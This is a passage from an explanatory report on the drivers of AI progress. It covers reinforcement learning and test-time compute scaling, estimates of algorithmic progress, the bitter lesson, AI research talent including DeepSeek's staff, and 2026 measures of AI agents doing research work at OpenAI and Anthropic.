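R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, close to what they found for their best method, a model achieves 80% of the possible gain at C = 2M and 94% at C = 4M. They preferred this S-shaped curve to a power law because it gave more stable fits and because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

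In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the pass rates measured over the next 50,000. Across three runs of the same method, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 2 percentage points.

That result is impressive for such erratic training, but it extrapolates only to twice the compute, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues extrapolated to about 128 times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the S-shaped curve alongside a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the measured range with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so it is hard to tell from a good fit there how near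 the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by using more precise numbers in the last layer's arithmetic. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who picks a method from short runs alone can easily pick the wrong one.

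### More compute for each answer

A model can also do better if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Generating each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with 10 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁴ for one of 10,000. Writing more tokens doesn't change the parameters, so the model's pre-training loss stays the same.

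In the 50-step task, suppose the model still succeeds at each step 90% of the time but can check its work and retry a failed step once. If the check is always right and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of failing at a step drops from 10% to 1%. The completion rate rises from 0.5% to about 60%. This takes roughly 10% more attempts, as well as the checking itself. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes or fails to notice them, so the gain is smaller.

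Developers can also let a model answer the same question many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If c is the coverage, the fitted curve is

ln c ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are negative. This is a power law in which −ln c takes the place of the loss. With a = −2 and b = −0.3 (numbers chosen for illustration), coverage is 14% with one attempt, 37% with ten, 61% with 100 and 78% with 1,000. The paper describes its fits as less exact than those for training, especially on a set of formal mathematics problems.

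The power law is surprising at first, because the chance of failing any single problem falls much faster. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is only 0.003%. But if it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is 90%. As k grows, the remaining failures come from ever harder problems, so improvement slows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to this spread of difficulty and notes that it becomes clear only when k is large. The paper suggests that pre-training loss might follow power laws for a similar reason, as a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates.

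High coverage is useful only if a person or program can tell which attempt is right, and a program can do this for a formal proof but not for legal advice. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), there is still no general scaling law for the compute a model uses when answering, because the methods differ too much and the gains depend on how hard the problems are and how accurate the feedback is.

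### What the loss formulas still predict

The formulas of Hoffmann and colleagues and their successors describe pre-training as well as ever, but a model's abilities now depend on more than pre-training. A forecast of ability based only on pre-training compute will be wrong about models like GPT-5, and about more models as later training phases grow. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models.

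Pre-training still affects how much the later phases can achieve. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to a much larger mixture-of-experts model, that model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. They left to future work a formula that combines pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement learning data. A developer can use the older formulas to estimate how well a model will predict text when reinforcement learning begins, but not how much it will improve during it.

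## Algorithms and the progress credited to them

Besides adding compute and data, developers improve their training methods, which is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Researchers measure this improvement as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score in 2024 and another needed 2 × 10²³ FLOP to reach it in 2025, algorithmic progress over that year was fivefold. Some researchers multiply training compute by this gain and call the product effective compute. After a fivefold gain, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have with the old method.

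### Progress as a remainder

Two models rarely reach the same score, so researchers usually work out how much of an improvement compute accounts for and credit the rest to algorithms. Suppose that with the methods of 2023, ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score. The best model of 2023 took 10²³ FLOP and scores 40, and the best model of 2025 took 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 65. Compute accounts for 10 of the 25 extra points. Gaining the other 15 points with the old methods would have meant multiplying compute by another 10^1.5, or about 32. The estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore 32-fold over two years, or 5.6-fold a year.

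Nobody looked at an algorithm in this calculation. The answer depends heavily on how many points compute adds, which researchers know only roughly:

| Points from ten times the compute | Points left over | Estimated algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.2-fold |
| 10 | 15 | 5.6-fold |
| 8 | 17 | 12-fold |

Anything that raises the score without adding to the counted FLOP is included in the remainder credited to algorithms. That includes better training text, help from a teacher model, longer answers, practice on questions like those in the test, and errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer and instead uses "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. At tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which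 came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Distillation can produce large savings of this kind; according to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Beren does count some recent changes as algorithmic, including DeepSeek's new form of attention and a new optimizer called Muon. He considers the success of reinforcement learning partly a data achievement, because models first had to become good enough to earn some reward.

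Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different texts are not comparable. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

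If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. But Patel and Han report a combined saving of 1.57-fold a year, which is only about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding one effect for the text and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, effects that add in test-score points don't necessarily multiply in compute savings, and much of what either change saves alone seems to overlap with what the other saves.

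The experiment may also overstate the role of data in large models. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and small models benefit most from careful filtering. Many changes to model recipes keep large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Patel and Han acknowledge both problems.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later estimate for image models by Erdil and Besiroglu, which comes to 2.5-fold a year.

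The standard estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold in roughly a decade up to 2023. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a formula to hundreds of models. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Their formula assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates progress over time. With other patterns, the fit overestimates progress, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho has since called this "potentially quite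 a devastating rebuttal".

In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues published a new estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To find out how much compute adds, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained all the models of a generation by the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models at any time, leaving out distilled ones, better methods added 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

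e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The estimates differ widely across the three generations. The estimate is fourfold a year with the slope from Llama 2 and about twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For a range of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks, from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute any model had used to reach each score. The median fall was 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the logarithms of the rates gave 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

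The individual rates range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest is extrapolated from less than seven months of data. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year that seem to confirm one another. Two are about the compute needed to train a model, and the third is about the compute needed to run one.

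### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's estimate measures how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability that some model already has. The main estimate in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" comes closer to measuring how much the best models would improve if developers stopped increasing compute.

Later developers can progress faster than the first because they can train on an existing strong model's output, know that the capability is possible, and may have learned how the first developer achieved it. Frontier progress is harder to measure than catching up because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody built. To estimate how much improved methods have contributed since 2012, researchers need to know how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with today's compute.

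The difference matters for rules based on training compute. Suppose a model first reaches a dangerous capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold a year, another developer needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. If it falls 60-fold, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", criticized MIRI's calculation in the discussion below the full post. He suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. The post's author removed both models and got 44-fold instead of 57-fold, while the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices. He added that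 newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He did agree that threefold a year is too low a figure for catching up.

Better algorithms let a developer reach an old level of performance with less compute, but they also help the leaders, so they don't necessarily close the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose budget keeps growing exponentially. The gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, but the richer developer may stay ahead permanently on a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

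### Gains that grow with scale

The estimates so far measure how fast the compute requirement fell, but they don't identify which inventions lowered it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the loss in performance.

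They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back older versions of its parts one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains from the modern parts were small:

- A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17.
- A newer way of telling the model the order of the tokens saved 1.44.
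- Rescaling the numbers before each block of calculations instead of after it saved 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer saved 1.67 over an older one.
- Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

Multiplying gains measured in separate ablations exaggerates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four parts resembling those of 2017. Based on the separate ablations, the modern model should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it works worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

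Before Transformers, the usual design for language models was the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues also included published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better vocabularies and better data, which brought the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

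They found a likely explanation when they trained both designs at many sizes. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, the loss fell with compute as a power law, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

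The other gain that changes with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan and colleagues' advice instead of Hoffmann and colleagues'. At the compute budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their totals are:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
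|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This is still 6.5 times less than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated, and better data may explain part of the difference.

The table relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest training runs behind it used less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers but have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more tuning. The figure of 3.7 was calculated from a formula rather than measured in an experiment,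 and it assumes that developers followed the published advice. It also uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give about 2.3. With any of these numbers, the move from LSTM to Transformer remains by far the largest saving.

If the result holds, a developer can record algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose researchers had stopped having new ideas after the mixture-of-experts Transformer and only trained larger versions of it. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would keep rising by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at a constant factor of 2. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without the older method used for comparison.

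Developers with little compute have gained far less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Over the same period, chips whose efficiency doubles every two years improve 32-fold. Methods that help only in large runs are also hard to recognize in small tests, so a shortage of compute could slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

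### Better designs and steeper curves

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues plotted error against dataset size, choosing the best model size at each point, and found that better model designs lowered the curve but barely changed its slope. Gundlach and colleagues plotted loss against compute and found that the Transformer pulls further ahead of the LSTM as compute grows. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups measured different curves.

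In the additive loss formula, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α+β), where α is the exponent for model size and β is the exponent for dataset size. A design that makes better use of extra parameters raises α and steepens the compute curve, even if β stays the same. For example, with β at 0.2, raising α from 0.10 to 0.17 raises the compute exponent from 0.067 to 0.092, which is nearly the whole difference between the LSTM and the Transformer. The compute experiments don't show that this happened, but it would reconcile the findings.

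Hestness and colleagues also never compared an LSTM with a Transformer. Their two language models were both recurrent networks, and the two Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested had nearly equal slopes too, at 0.089 and 0.093. Both sets of experiments suggest that refining a design mostly shifts its curve. The newer experiments also suggest that replacing the design altogether can make the curve steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. The two sets of results conflict only under the view that the data alone determine every exponent.

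### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

In Ho and colleagues' 2024 figures, compute contributed more than algorithms. Over the period they studied, training compute grew by about seven powers of ten, and better methods had the same effect as a little over four more. On a log scale, compute accounts for about 62% of the progress and algorithms for 38%. Their newer work suggests that algorithms contributed slightly more than compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, or a little over half. But the plausible range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or roughly 20% to 90% of the total.

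The ranges are wide because compute and methods improved together. Suppose compute grows fivefold every year, methods also improve, and scores rise by 12 points a year. Crediting 7 points to compute and 5 to methods fits the record perfectly, and so does crediting 10 and 2. To tell which split is right, researchers need cases where only one changed. They could train a very large model with old methods, but that would be expensive and produce a poor model. Training small models with new methods is cheap, but it misses any gain that appears only at scale.

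Even perfect experiments would not settle how to divide credit between algorithms and compute, because an algorithm's benefit can depend on how much compute is used. In Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale ablations, moving from an LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed about sixfold. They extrapolate a 352-fold reduction at 2023 compute levels. The new design therefore gets credit for a factor of 6 if we count it before the growth in compute, and 352 if we count it after. Data and algorithms can depend on each other in the same way. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that problems with checkable answers would be useless as training data without the reinforcement learning method that uses them.

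Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, add another possible source of progress, which is know-how that a company keeps to itself. They collected results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and left out reasoning models. With y as the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, they fitted

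ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. Between the first and last of three periods, this progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' older estimate. All of the gain occurred by the middle period, so it doesn't look like steady growth.

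Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Models from the same company also differed, with a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient ones. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the company explained 14%, while 47% remained unexplained. The company effect covers whatever differs between companies other than measured compute. Mertens and colleagues note that this may include good datasets and teacher models, whose compute their figures leave out.

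They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, the log odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company know-how 0.3, but the remainder not explained by these factors was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B.

That large negative remainder suggests an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI never published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 200 times GPT-4's compute. At the price given earlier for a run the size of GPT-4's, a run that large would have cost around $21 billion, but OpenAI spent only about $5 billion on all its research and development compute in 2024. If the true figure were ten times GPT-4's compute, the contribution of compute would drop from 2.9 to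 about 1.9, which would still be the largest contribution, and the negative remainder would almost disappear. Compute also remained the largest source of frontier gains when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates.

Methods and data matter more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the exam fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company know-how contributing about equally. Compute therefore mostly explains why the best models improved, while methods and data explain why a modest model now takes much less compute.

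### The bitter lesson

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that make use of more compute far outperform, in the long run, methods that build in human knowledge of a task. The essay is about which algorithms to look for, though people sometimes cite it for the claim that algorithms don't matter. Sutton's argument has four premises.

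**Compute keeps getting cheaper.** Research projects last a few years, so researchers tend to plan as if their compute were fixed. Over longer periods, far more becomes available. This has been true so far, but most of the recent growth in training compute came from larger budgets, which can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. If compute grows more slowly, methods that save it will stay valuable for longer.

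**Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back.** He grants that researchers who program in their own understanding of chess or speech usually see quick improvements, but he holds that their systems later level off and that the systems' complexity makes it harder to use more compute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that successful systems also contain human insight. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. One answer is that this assumption applies to almost any picture, unlike a rule about cats. The dispute is then over how much knowledge to build in, and Sutton's premise gives no exact limit.

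**Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with compute, without an obvious limit.** The Transformer fits this description well, since its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. But the LSTM is also a general learning method, and it apparently scales worse. Researchers therefore can't choose a method by its generality alone, and people had to invent and test the better one. Learning also needs data. If data accounts for as much progress as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, researchers now use some of the human knowledge they once wrote into programs to choose training text.

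General methods that rely on computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human strategy. The same happened in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning replaced hand-written rules. These are strong examples, but Sutton chose them in hindsight, and each of these fields had either clear rules or plenty of recorded data. They are weaker evidence about tasks where examples are scarce and nobody can check the answers automatically.

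Whether the lesson applies also depends on how long someone can wait. A company that needs a working product next year, with the chips it already has, may be right to build its engineers' knowledge into the system, even if a more general system outperforms it five years later.

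## Talent

Better algorithms, cleaner data and well-run training all depend on talent, the people who do AI research and engineering. AI also depends on other labour, such as that of the workers who labelled ImageNet's 14 million pictures, but an employer could replace any of those workers within a day. Insight, the ideas that talented people produce, is easier to share than talent itself, though fitting a published design to a new cluster and dataset still takes skilled staff.

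### How people change a model's error

No scaling law contains a term for talent. In the additive loss formula, people can lower the loss only by choosing a better model size N and dataset size D, or by finding text and methods that improve the constants and exponents. Gopher, for example, took almost twice the compute it needed because DeepMind's staff had not yet run the experiments that showed a better split between model size and data. In the formula, the gain from a better split comes from changing N and D, while studies of algorithmic progress count it as a better algorithm.

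Engineers also keep a developer's existing compute from going to waste. The GPT-4-sized run described earlier would take 39 days on 20,000 chips. Suppose a fault stops it and the engineers need a week to find the fault. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost about $19 million. If the end date is fixed, the run loses 18% of its compute, and the reducible loss is about 4% higher.

These jobs depend on one another. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), before an improvement reaches a finished model, researchers have to design it, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and fit it into the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so a company with brilliant theorists but too few engineers may make slow progress.

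### Four ways of counting talent

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | People an employer can assign to research | Skill, and how many do research themselves |
| Publications and citations | Work that others can read and build on | Secret methods, failed experiments and most engineering |
| Pay | What employers will bid for a person | Whether the bid reflects skill, rivalry or the employer's wealth |
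| Moves between countries and firms | Where people train and where they end up | What they know when they move |

Headcounts depend on how jobs are defined. OpenAI's figures for researchers, for instance, include everyone in its research organisation, even managers and people who build infrastructure. Citations at least reflect the quality of someone's work, but they favour older researchers and those whose employers let them publish. Contributions to open source projects show some of the engineering work that papers leave out, and companies also look for recruits in these projects.

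None of the four measures captures unpublished know-how. The people who ran a company's earlier experiments know which ideas failed and which settings made a large run unstable. A researcher who changes employers can take some of this knowledge along, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat those experiments. Migration data include the move, but not whether the researcher knew anything valuable.

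Pay should reflect some of this knowledge, because employers can bid for it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, so the figure is uncertain, but a bonus that large could make commercial sense. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute that year, according to Epoch AI. With that budget, a researcher whose decisions saved just over 1% of compute spending would cover the bonus within a year. The same researcher would be worth far less to a university with a few dozen chips. Very high pay therefore partly reflects how much compute an employer has, and it can rise without researchers becoming more skilled.

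### What researchers say limits their work

*"The Main Resource Is the Human"* (CSET, 2023) reports the results of the survey mentioned earlier, in which more than 400 AI researchers in the United States said what held back their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey's method. CSET had email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. In 2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together less than 2% of the list. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

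The respondents rated how important different inputs had been to the success of the project from the past five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

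Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

Respondents answered differently about the field as a whole. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, while only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had. For the next decade, the share fell to 40% for compute and rose from 31% to 53% for better algorithms. Respondents may have valued skill on their own projects more than a larger number of researchers, which would reconcile these answers with the 90% who stressed talent.

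The survey may understate the need for compute. Researchers choose projects they can carry out, and one respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." The budget question also measures what people lack at current prices. Because 82% of the academics used computers at their own institutions, often already paid for, it makes sense that they would spend extra money on staff.

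Gelles and colleagues found little difference between academia and industry. Both groups reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project, although academics may have used slower GPUs, and both were about equally worried about future access to compute. These findings may not apply to the companies that build the largest models, because the industry group was 120 people at companies of all kinds. The clearest difference was that heavy users of compute worried much more than light users about getting enough. Among heavy users, academics worried most.

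Musser, the 2023 report's lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should serve the field as a whole and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is a good argument about university funding, but a forecast of the most capable models depends on those anomalous cases, and the survey contains little evidence about them. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that compute also limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Academics and frontier developers can therefore face different limits. The survey also did not cover how much hiring more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

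### The researchers behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models surprised many people in the United States, who had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the American leaders. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the careers of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's five main technical papers and finds that more than half had never left China to study or work. The Hoover Institution, which published the full study, reports that Zegart and Johnston found career histories for 201 of the 223. Of these, 171 were affiliated with a Chinese institution at the time of the study and 15 with an American employer. Only 49, or 24%, had ever held a research position in the United States, and 63% of them stayed for just one year, according to the full study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

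The study also found that a "key team" of 31 top contributors at DeepSeek averaged more than 1,500 citations each, which contradicts the story that the company succeeded with inexperienced staff. The Decoder adds that citations were spread fairly evenly across DeepSeek's core team, while OpenAI had a few researchers with far more than the rest.

A later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, gives a median of roughly 700 citations for the key team at the time of the first study. This is less than half the average, which a few very highly cited people pulled up. The median has since risen to 1,200 for the key team and from 249 to 681 for all authors. Part of the increase came from researchers citing DeepSeek's own work from 2025, so anyone using today's counts would overestimate how prominent the team was before it became famous.

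The update found that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States also returned to China. The 80 with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them are now in China.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States relies too heavily on export controls and should compete harder for talent. Their data show that a company can staff a leading laboratory mainly with researchers trained in China. The data can't show how much of DeepSeek's success came from its staff and how much from its chips, because that would require a comparison with equally skilled teams that had more or less compute. A list of authors also doesn't show what unpublished methods returning researchers may have brought with them.

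### AI systems as research labour

Developers can now add research labour without hiring, by giving work to AI agents that write code, run it and act on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic published measures of this in 2026, but each company was reporting on its own products, using internal records that outsiders can't examine.

OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

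The figure of 3.1 measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours solving a problem, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as the number of researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's other figures also suggest that the agents' role is limited. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's compute had grown too, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents.

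Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. Eight times the code would mean eight times the research only if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. People also write more code when it takes less effort, so the true factor is smaller. Kwa's estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

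In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge AI's effect on their own productivity accurately. The March poll also relies on self-assessment.

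Anthropic tested research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This comparison favours the model because the cases were selected for the researcher's poor choice. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

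In September, Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where Claude does large parts of the work under close direction, and nothing had reached AL5.

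AI agents' share of the work can differ from their share of progress. Anthropic notes that its staff use Claude for jobs nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs. If agents take on many such jobs, their share of the work rises even though they replace no human labour.

### An independent test of research ability

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They took the central research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage,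 a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then argued that no good solution of that kind existed.

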